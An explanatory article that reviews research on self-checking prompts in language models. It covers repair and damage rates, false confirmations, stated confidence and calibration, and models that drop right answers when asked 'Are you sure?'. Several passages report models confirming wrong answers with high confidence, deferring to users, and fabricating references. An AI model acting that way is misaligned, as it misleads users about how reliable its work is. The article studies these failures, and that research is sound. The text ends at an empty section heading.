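# Self-Checking Prompts in Language Models and the Accuracy of Scientific Text

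## What a self-checking prompt is and how its effect is measured

A self-checking prompt is one or more instructions that tell a language model to examine its own answer before giving a final one. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it receives by adding one word or piece of a word (a token) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. Without access to a search engine or a database, the model can answer only from the prompt and from what training stored in its numerical settings.

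A plausible continuation can be false, and researchers call such output hallucination. In scientific writing, it is often a precise detail that seems to have been looked up, such as a chemical formula or a reference. False references are the easiest of these errors to count. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses gave a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes, and only 31.8% got every field of the reference right. Across all 26 models, even a reference to a real paper often had the right first author followed by invented coauthors.

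Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered those collections in 2025. They counted the untraceable references in excess of the rate before chatbots, so the estimate cannot be used to identify which individual references are false. A separate audit of biomedical papers, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

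Having the model check itself is an attractive remedy because it needs only more prompts, not retraining or a library. It assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. In a 2024 critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded that, for the models of that time, this held only in tasks whose answers are exceptionally easy to verify.

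### Four stages

A self-checking loop is a sequence of prompts in which a model writes an answer, checks it, and then revises or keeps it. The version below has four stages. It uses made-up model replies to a question about the molecular formula of ampicillin, a penicillin antibiotic.

| Stage | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | The question, with an instruction to restate the task | "Give the number of atoms of each element in one molecule of ampicillin." |
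| Generate | The question and the restatement, with an instruction to answer | "C16H19N3O5S" |
| Check | The question and the draft, with an instruction to look for errors | "Penicillins contain nitrogen and sulfur. The formula has both. No error found." |
| Confirm | All the earlier text, with an instruction to give a final answer and a confidence | "The formula is C16H19N3O5S. Confidence: high." |

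The answer is wrong because C16H19N3O5S is the formula for amoxicillin, a close relative of ampicillin with one more oxygen atom. The check was sensible, but it tested a property that both drugs share, and its favourable verdict then went into the prompt for the last stage. A false confirmation is a wrong answer that the model examines and then declares correct.

If the check had found a fault, the model would have received the draft again with the criticism and rewritten it. Designs differ in how they divide this work. Kamoi and colleagues describe three stages (initial response, feedback, refinement), while *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts for some tasks and adds a third, for a separate written critique, for others. The stage in which the model criticises its own draft is usually called reflection. *The Prompt Engineering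 Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends running it in a new conversation and against criteria set beforehand, because asking a model to reflect on a mistake in the same conversation rarely works.

"Self-reassurance" here means the confirmation stage, the last of the four, in which the model declares its answer correct or states its confidence. Whether this declaration is informative is a separate question from whether the loop improves the answer. Self-reassurance is not an established technical term. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) lists the terms in use as self-reflection, self-refine, self-correction and self-improvement. The closest term is probably "self-affirmation reflection", used in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) for a passage in which a model approves or merely repeats what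 it has already written, often with words like "that's correct".

### Intrinsic and external checks

The ampicillin loop is intrinsic self-correction because it uses only the question, the draft and the model itself. An external check uses something from outside the model, such as a paper, a program or a person. For ampicillin, it could be one query to PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds, which would return the formula with four oxygens.

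Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested an external checking loop and self-criticism without tools on the same kind of question. The loop compared each checkable statement in a model's answer with a database and sent back the correct value only when the two disagreed. Among the formulas the models committed to, the share of wrong ones fell from 22% to 4%. Self-criticism changed that share by at most one percentage point; rereading a draft cannot supply a formula the model never learned.

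### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it is true. It is faithful if its source supports it, whether or not it is true. Suppose the source is a data sheet that gives only ampicillin's formula. An answer that adds that the drug came into use in 1961 is factual but unfaithful, because the sheet gives no date. An answer that copies a misprint from the sheet is faithful but false.

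Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally distinguish two criteria for hallucination. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. A claim is a single statement from a longer text that can be checked separately. Under the factual criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true claim the reference does not support is therefore hallucinated only under the faithfulness criterion. Using 900 answers that a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness, the researchers found that automated judges usually agreed better with the annotator when prompted to assess whether claims were true instead of whether the reference supported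 them.

Unsupported additions still deserve suspicion. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) studied much older systems that wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, and found that over 90% of what they added beyond the article was wrong.

The distinction also limits what an external check can establish, since a database lookup directly tests only whether an answer agrees with the database. Polat and colleagues found this problem when checking band gaps, an electronic property of materials. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database held values calculated with a method that underestimates band gaps by one to two electronvolts.

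### Repair, damage and the break-even point

A self-checking loop can correct wrong answers, but it can also make right answers wrong. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort the results into four groups: right and kept right, right and made wrong, wrong and made right, and wrong and left wrong.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the loop. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that the loop makes right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers that survive amount to *a*(1 − *d*) and the repaired ones to (1 − *a*)*r*, so

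new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*

The loop helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ad*. Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this condition comes from arithmetic, not theory, and holds exactly for any fixed set of answers scored by the same rule before and after the loop.

The same loop can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many claims are right at the start. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 5%, a loop that starts with 80 of 100 claims right will on average repair 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoil 4 of the 80 right ones, a net gain of 2. If 90 are right at the start, it will on average repair 3 and spoil 4.5, a net loss of 1.5.

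| Right at the start, of 100 | Repaired | Damaged | Right afterwards | Repair rate needed, as a multiple of the damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 78.75 | 3 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 82 | 4 |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5 | 9 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 | 19 |

The last column is *a*/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as initial accuracy increases. At 95% initial accuracy, a loop that makes more than about one in 19 right answers wrong lowers overall accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer. A loop that improved a weak model's accuracy can therefore reduce that of a better successor if the rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones stay the same.

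Repeating the loop does not avoid this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy settles at *r*/(*r* + *d*) regardless of where it began. In the example, that is about 86%, which is also the break-even point, so accuracy gradually rises towards it in a text that starts at 80% and falls towards it in one that starts at 90%. Their predictions closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds, but in those tests the model saw only its latest answer each time.

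The net figure also doesn't show how many errors remain. In the first case, 82 claims are right after the loop and 18 are wrong. The loop failed to repair 14 of these and introduced the other 4. If the confirmation stage approves everything, all 18 false claims will look checked to the reader.

Polat and colleagues split the repair rate into the chance that the check flags a wrong claim and the chance that a flagged claim then comes out right. For their database loop on formulas, these were 82% and 97%, giving a repair rate of about 80%. Damage likewise requires both a false alarm on a right claim and a rewrite that makes it wrong. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), they added a second detector that looked for disagreement among repeated answers. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to at least 94% where the values could be extracted. Accuracy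 did not improve, because the detector also flagged most of the right answers it examined and could not supply correct values for the wrong ones.

In the 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a prompt telling the model to be more critical raised both the repair rate and the damage rate, and a prompt urging confidence lowered both.

### Oracle labels and weak first drafts

Some experiments give the loop oracle labels, which identify the wrong answers in advance. If the loop revises only those answers, the damage rate is zero by construction, regardless of what the model would have done to the right ones. The formula simplifies to *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, so the score cannot fall.

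Kamoi and colleagues call these experiments unrealistic because nobody using a model on a real question already has the correct answer. They found this problem in two influential methods. RCI prompting doesn't revise an answer that matches the correct one, and Reflexion bases its feedback on whether the two match.

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When a model got a question wrong, it was shown the correct answer, wrote a reflection on its mistake, and tried again after software had blanked out the answer in that reflection. Every type of reflection raised every model's score, but so did a control in which the model was told only that its first answer was wrong. On a question with four options, guessing among the other three succeeds a third of the time, which would raise a score of 80% to almost 87% without any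 reflection.

Reitich applies the distinction between repaired and damaged answers to an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. With oracle labels, correct answers rose from 191 to 195, so the loop repaired exactly four. Without labels, they fell from 191 to 183. These totals show only the net change. The loop may have damaged 8 answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record every answer before and after the loop.

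A loop can also look effective because the first draft was needlessly bad. Kamoi and colleagues point to Self-Refine, a widely cited loop. In some tasks, its first prompt contained examples that did not fit the task, while its later prompts had proper instructions. Other systems search the web when correcting a draft but not when writing it. In both cases *a* is lower than it could be, which leaves more errors to correct.

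After excluding such studies, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompted models improve their own answers in general tasks without outside information, but it found wide agreement that reliable external feedback helps. The first finding now needs some qualification, because Stav and colleagues found gains with newer models without using oracle labels. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, a property few scientific claims share.

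### Equal computing budgets

Stav and colleagues compared each loop with the model's first answer. A Self-Refine-style loop with three rounds of criticism and rewriting calls the model seven times, and more computation tends to raise accuracy by itself. Any improvement over a single call could therefore come from the extra computation rather than the criticism.

The usual remedy is to give the single-pass method the same amount of computation. The model answers the question seven times independently and returns the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt, a majority of seven attempts is right about 71% of the time, even though the model never checks its work. Neither voting nor rereading helps when the model never learned the relevant fact.

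Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared several methods with voting when both used the same number of tokens, including those in critiques. Across 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, no method reliably beat voting, and the methods scored lower than voting in all 18 comparisons in which the model inspected its own output. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Mirzaei also found that when Reflexion was left to decide when to stop, the smallest model approved all its first answers and never retried a question, with no outward sign that the loop had become a single pass.

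Counting votes is simple when the answer is a formula or a number. A review article has no single answer, so an equal-compute baseline would require generating several drafts and picking one by a fixed rule.

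## The final confirmation: metacognitive prompting and stated confidence

The ampicillin loop ended with the model repeating a wrong formula and stating high confidence in it. Metacognitive prompting also asks the model to end by confirming its answer and stating its confidence. Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, named the method after metacognition, the psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking. A single prompt contains the question followed by five instructions, and the model responds to all five in one reply.

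### Five instructions in one prompt

Their worked example uses two questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. One is about the world's most beautiful beaches and the other is about the most beautiful beach, and the model has to determine whether they are paraphrases.

| Stage | Instruction | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text interpretation | Clarify the meaning of both questions | Both ask about beautiful beaches |
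| Preliminary judgement | Make a first comparison of subject, context and meaning | One asks about several beaches, the other about one |
| Evaluation of the judgement | Assess the first judgement critically and redo it if unsure | The questions are essentially similar |
| Final decision | Confirm the decision and give reasons | They are paraphrases, since both seek the same kind of information |
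| Confidence assessment | State a confidence from 0 to 100% and explain it | 95% |

The last two rows make up the confirmation stage. By the time the model states its confidence, the text it is continuing already contains a decision and an argument for it.

Wang and Zhao tried the prompt on ten collections of language tasks, using 600 examples from each. Four were general, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Three were biomedical and covered finding chemical names, classifying drug interactions, and judging how a statement relates to a clinical note. The other three involved sorting legal texts. None required the model to write a scientific passage. The models were Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models have long since replaced them all.

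The main comparison was with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Without worked examples in the prompt, the five instructions raised the models' average scores by 4.8% to 6.4% relative to chain-of-thought. With five worked examples, they beat a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers by 2.2% to 3.5%. On the clinical notes, GPT-3.5 rose from 70.6% to 76.4% and GPT-4 from 78.2% to 81.1%. The largest relative gains, 15.0% to 26.9%, were in classifying European Union laws, where even GPT-4 started from a score of only 37.4. Wang and Zhao reported the best of several runs, which probably inflates the absolute scores. They also compared whole prompts, so it is unclear how much the confidence stage contributed, if anything.

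They classed 68.3% of the remaining errors as overthinking, in which the model made a simple task complicated, and 31.7% as overcorrection, in which the model moved too far from a sound first reading during the critical stage. In one example, the model had to decide whether "excite" meant the same thing when applied to neurons and to a crowd watching fireworks. It first judged, correctly, that the meanings differed. On reassessment it reasoned that both uses involved triggering a reaction, switched to the wrong answer, and gave a confidence of 90%.

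Wang and Zhao also compared stated confidence with correctness across all models and datasets:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 6.8% |

The models expressed high confidence in 88.1% of their answers, and 37% of those confident answers were wrong. An earlier draft of the paper, which included one more model and a partly different set of tasks, reported that only 5.9% of answers were confident but wrong. Both versions used the same prompt, so the published figure is not a fixed property of the method.

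### University science and engineering questions

A year later, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested metacognitive prompting on scientific questions. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, they put 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight different prompts. Their version of metacognitive prompting kept the instructions to clarify the question, propose an answer, assess it critically and confirm it with reasons, but left out the numerical confidence. The study therefore tests how the prompt affects answers but doesn't test whether the model's confidence in them indicates whether they are correct.

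On multiple-choice questions in English, GPT-4 scored 51.8% when asked directly, 65.0% with the metacognitive prompt and 64.4% with a plain request for step-by-step reasoning. The margin of error was ±1.7 points. The step-by-step request therefore produced nearly all of the metacognitive prompt's improvement over direct questions, without any instruction to check or confirm.

The results for open questions were less clear because they depended on who graded the answers. Borges and colleagues had 28 teaching staff grade 933 answers from 11 courses, and had GPT-4 grade the same answers.

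| Grader of GPT-4's answers | Step-by-step prompt | Metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching staff | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 | 70.9 | 67.7 |

Staff gave higher average grades to the metacognitive answers, while GPT-4, grading its own work, gave higher average grades to the others. The margins of error on these averages were seven to nine points, so neither ranking is reliable. Staff and GPT-4 gave the same grade to fewer than half of the answers. The human graders also complained of long replies that gave a lot of relevant information without solving the problem, and of some fabricated references.

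### What a confirmation is worth

A reader who sees only the final text needs to know how likely a confirmed answer is to be right. This depends on the share of answers that are right just before the confirmation stage (*a*), the share of right answers that the model confirms (*u*), and the share of wrong answers that it confirms (*v*).

Of all answers, a fraction *au* are right and confirmed. A fraction (1 − *a*)*v* are wrong and confirmed, and these are the false confirmations. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, then amounts to dividing the first group by the sum of both:

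P(right, given confirmed) = *au* / (*au* + (1 − *a*)*v*)

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right and the model confirms 784 (98%) of those. The table varies only the share of the 200 wrong answers that the model confirms.

| Wrong answers confirmed | False confirmations | All confirmed answers | Chance that a confirmed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 196 | 980 | 80% |
| 90% | 180 | 964 | 81% |
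| 50% | 100 | 884 | 89% |
| 20% | 40 | 824 | 95% |
| 4% | 8 | 792 | 99% |

In the first row, the model approves right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval doesn't make an answer any more likely to be right. In the second row, approval raises that likelihood by about one percentage point. A model that approves everything approves all the right answers, so the value of a confirmation depends almost entirely on how often the model rejects wrong ones.

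The same rule is simpler in odds. Before confirmation, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1, and confirmation multiplies them by *u*/*v*. If *v* is 90%, the multiplier is 1.09 and the odds become about 4.4 to 1. If *v* is 20%, the multiplier is 4.9 and the odds become 19.6 to 1. A second confirmation multiplies the odds by the same amount only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. They rarely are when one model does both checks, because the same gaps in its knowledge affect both.

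If high confidence counts as confirmation, the formula can be applied to Wang and Zhao's table. Their models confirmed 92% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, which gives a multiplier of about 1.1. An answer had a 60.7% chance of being right before the model stated its confidence and a 63.1% chance after it stated high confidence. Low confidence was more informative, since only 43% of those answers were right, but the models stated it for just 12% of answers.

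### Asking the model to think again

A model can also confirm an answer by keeping it when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to answer briefly and then, whether or not the first answer was right, to think again carefully. They used 187 questions about causes, such as whether a nurse's mistake caused a death, and 250 about whether an argument was logically valid. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

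| Questions and model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of all answers kept | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, GPT-4o | 67% | 87% | 77% | 83% | 70% |
| Causes, GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 49% | 14% | 39% | 89% |
| Causes, Mistral | 68% | 20% | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| Logic, GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 70% | 82% | 68% |
| Logic, GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 17% | 2% | 12% | 93% |
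| Logic, Mistral | 68% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 80% |

As in the second row of the Bayes table, GPT-4o kept most of its answers, right or wrong, so its persistence was weak evidence that an answer was right. GPT-4 Turbo was usually right when it persisted, but it abandoned about half of its right answers on causal questions and five in six on logic questions. A confirmation stage as strict as GPT-4 Turbo's could pick out a small set of reliable answers, provided that nobody treats the answers the model switches to as corrections.

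The logic questions also show how easily users can misjudge a model from experience. GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers on these questions, so a user who asks it to reconsider only after spotting a mistake will see almost perfect self-correction. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its handler. Experiments that use oracle labels create the same illusion.

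Asking a second time added little. On questions about causes, 89% of the GPT-4 Turbo answers that remained after one request were right, compared with 90% of those that remained after two. For GPT-4o, the figures were 70% and 72%. On logic questions, every GPT-4 Turbo answer that remained after two requests was right, but these made up only 4% of the set, or about ten questions.

The wording of the request mattered far more. Pawitan and Holmes tried a softer version, which explained that they always ask the model to double-check, and then repeated it after first asking for a confidence score. On the questions about causes, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after the plain request, 71% after the softer one and 1% after the softer one when it had just stated its confidence. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 61%, 50% and 33%. Stating its confidence can evidently make a model keep its answer,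 right or wrong, which is a problem for any loop that asks for confidence and then runs one more check.

The confidence scores were a poor guide to accuracy. On the logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a score of 100 out of 100 but got only 62% and 66% right. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o's scores were more informative. It was right 80% of the time when its score was at least 95 and 60% of the time when its score was lower. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about the same in both ranges. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds instead, GPT-4o offered even odds, which would be fair for a pure guess, on 55% of the questions about causes.

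### "Are you sure?"

Not all newer models behave better. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a test designed to limit overlap with training data. After each first answer, they tried three separate follow-ups: the question "Are you sure?", the statement "You are wrong!", and a request for a confidence from 1 to 100. None of these contained information about the problem. The brackets in the table show wrong answers made right and right answers made wrong.

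| Model | Right at first, of 200 | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (+7, −2) | 166 (+11, −14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (+6, −72) | 114 (+11, −30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (+10, −9) | 49 (+11, −93) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (+12, −6) | 77 (+18, −14) |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers after a mild question but kept most of them when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. Saadat and Nemzer attribute the pattern to conversational habits, including deference to the user, rather than a single underlying level of certainty. The two models had nearly equal initial accuracy but reacted in opposite ways, which fits that explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

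These counts also give a lower bound on how often an answer is right if the model repeats it after being asked "Are you sure?" The bound assumes that the model repeated every answer that was wrong both times, because the counts do not show when it switched to a different wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 167 right answers and at most 24 wrong ones, so a repeated answer was at least 87% likely to be right, up from 84.5% for its initial answers. GPT-5.2 repeated 61 right answers and at most 61 wrong ones, so a repeated answer could have been right as little as 50% of the time, down from 66.5% for its initial answers.

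### Scoring stated confidence

To score the confidence ratings, Saadat and Nemzer added the stated number when the answer was right, subtracted it when the answer was wrong, and took the average. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, GPT-5.2 42.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 39.4 and Llama 4 Scout −8.9. They interpreted Gemini's score as good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would also score 69.0 by giving 100 every time. GPT-5.2, which dropped 72 right answers when asked whether it was sure, would have scored only 33.0 that way, so its 42.7 is stronger evidence that it gave lower confidence ratings to its wrong answers.

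The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.20 if it always claims certainty and 0.16 if it always says 80%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this score on 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated random guessing.

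*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a later audit of question answering by AI agents from six companies, points the same way, though results varied by developer. OpenAI's model stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. It put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, so its confidence hardly distinguished one from another. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other. Across all six companies, 72% of wrong answers with a stated confidence had one above 80. A provisional rescoring, which reclassified some answers, lowers that figure to about 50%.

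Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach. Its estimates were far too high, but more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve than to those it didn't. A user could have ignored the percentages and used the ranking as a rough guide to where to start.

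Even ranking answers by stated confidence can fail to separate right from wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age group. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high rating mainly reflected which model had given it.

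### Confirmation inside reasoning models

Many recent models check their work without being prompted to. Developers train these reasoning models to write out long working before they give a final answer, and the models often continue working after they first reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this later working in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open models of 2025, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, to five sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Another language model extracted every line that stated a possible answer, and human readers judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct.

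Kang and colleagues defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already given, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

The 90% figure combines confirmations of correct answers with confirmations of wrong ones, and a model that is right four times in five at the first attempt should confirm most of its answers. The change in accuracy is a better guide to how much reflection helps. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate answer and the final one. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model, went from 89.1% to 90.6%, and Qwen3-8B from 81.2% to 84.7%. The reflection after the first answer took up between a sixth and nearly half of the text, and it reduced the number of wrong answers by about 7% to 19%, depending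 on the model.

The models also restated or reconsidered their answers more often on the easier problems, where checking was less needed. Magistral Small, for instance, produced about nine candidate answers per solution on the easiest set and about four on the two hardest.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether training could make reflection better at correcting mistakes. They trained two smaller models on solutions with different numbers of reflections. Training on solutions with six reflections instead of one raised final accuracy by about 4 points on average, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. In a second experiment, they varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection fixed a mistake, from none to all. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

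## Asking a model to reconsider with no new information

In the solutions that Kang and colleagues studied, models reconsidered their answers without being asked. In most experiments on intrinsic self-correction, the experimenter instead gives the finished answer back to the model in a separate prompt and asks it to look for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test that later studies still take as their starting point.

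### Three prompts, with and without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues asked the model a question, then asked it to review its answer and find problems, and then asked it to use those problems to write a better answer. They allowed two rounds of review and revision, for a total of five calls to the model. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts, here without any articles to consult).

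They ran the loop with and without oracle labels. With the labels, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was correct. Without them, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, revised with oracle labels | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without labels | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
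| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, revised with oracle labels | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4, two rounds without labels | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. Even the gains with labels may have little to do with reflection. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses among the remaining four would include the right one half the time. If GPT-3.5 had guessed this way instead of reviewing its answers, it would have scored about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the labels.

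Without labels, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this collection often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards a wrong one. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

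In one successful repair, GPT-3.5 corrected its answer but misidentified its mistake. The problem concerns a host who invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When asked to find problems, it identified the figure of 0.75 bags per guest as the mistake, although the question itself states that figure. Its new calculation still gave the correct $24. In another case, it correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75, then reported a mistake when asked for one and abandoned the right answer.

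### Voting and better first prompts

Huang and colleagues also compared voting with multi-agent debate, another kind of self-criticism, in which several copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. They did not compare voting with the three-prompt loop. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Debate among three copies raised accuracy to 83.2% after one round, which took six responses, and 83.0% after a second round, which brought the total to nine. Majority voting was simpler and more accurate, scoring 85.3% with six independent answers and 88.2% with nine.

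In one writing task, self-review helped only when the first prompt was unclear. Self-Refine asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but did not clearly state that it must use all of them. The review prompt then asked which concepts were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran this, reviewing and revising raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1% in seven calls. When they told the model at the outset to include all the concepts, a single call covered 81.8%, and adding the review loop lowered that to 75.1%.

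### The wording of the request

The prompt "Find problems with your answer" implies that the answer has problems. *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (2024) found that models told to look for a mistake are more likely to conclude that they have made one, and so change right answers. Most prompts in the research literature had this bias. More conservative prompts led to higher accuracy.

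Huang and colleagues had tried different wordings too. The table gives accuracy after one round of review, on 200 questions from each collection.

| Request | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 62.0% | 64.0% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| The answer may be right or wrong; report any serious problems | 43.5% | 37.5% | 88.0% | 81.5% |
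| Determine whether it is correct; if not, find the problems | 46.5% | 26.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Verify whether it is correct and explain | 58.0% | 24.0% | 91.0% | 81.5% |

None of the wordings raised a score. In mathematics, the plain request to verify lowered both models' scores the least, but on CommonSenseQA it gave Llama 2 its worst result. For GPT-4 Turbo on mathematics, the best and worst wordings differed by only six questions, so that ranking is weak evidence by itself.

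### Where the older models gained

Repeating the request can also imply that the last answer was wrong. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* avoided this by having GPT-3.5 write four independent answers, criticise each one, and then write a final answer from all the answers and criticisms. A control condition left out the criticisms.

Scores were higher with criticism on TruthfulQA but lower on HotpotQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the researchers automatically scored how close each answer was to reference answers. The score was 66.8 for a single answer, 60.7 for the control and 72.8 with criticism. On HotpotQA, where they marked 1,000 answers by hand, accuracy was 80.3% for a single answer, 80.8% for the control and 76.2% with criticism.

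The HotpotQA results also show a problem with automatic marking. Under exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if its wording matches the reference, the score fell by 13.5 points instead of 4. Much of the apparent harm therefore probably came from changes in wording. Huang and colleagues used exact matching on HotpotQA, so their figures there may also exaggerate the harm.

To find out why the effect varied, the researchers sorted the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of the candidate answers were right. In a version with ten candidates, some of which they had deliberately made wrong, criticism stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because having more right candidates leaves revision fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The effect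 of difficulty is more informative, since criticism still helped on hard questions at levels of initial accuracy where it did harm on easy ones.

They suggest using reflection when initial answers are unreliable, and estimating reliability from how much repeated answers agree. This estimate takes little compute, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. They also asked GPT-4 to estimate how many candidate answers were right, but the results were unsatisfactory.

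All of these experiments used models released by 2024. Newer models write better first answers and follow instructions more closely, so the size and even the direction of the effect could have changed.

### Puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check

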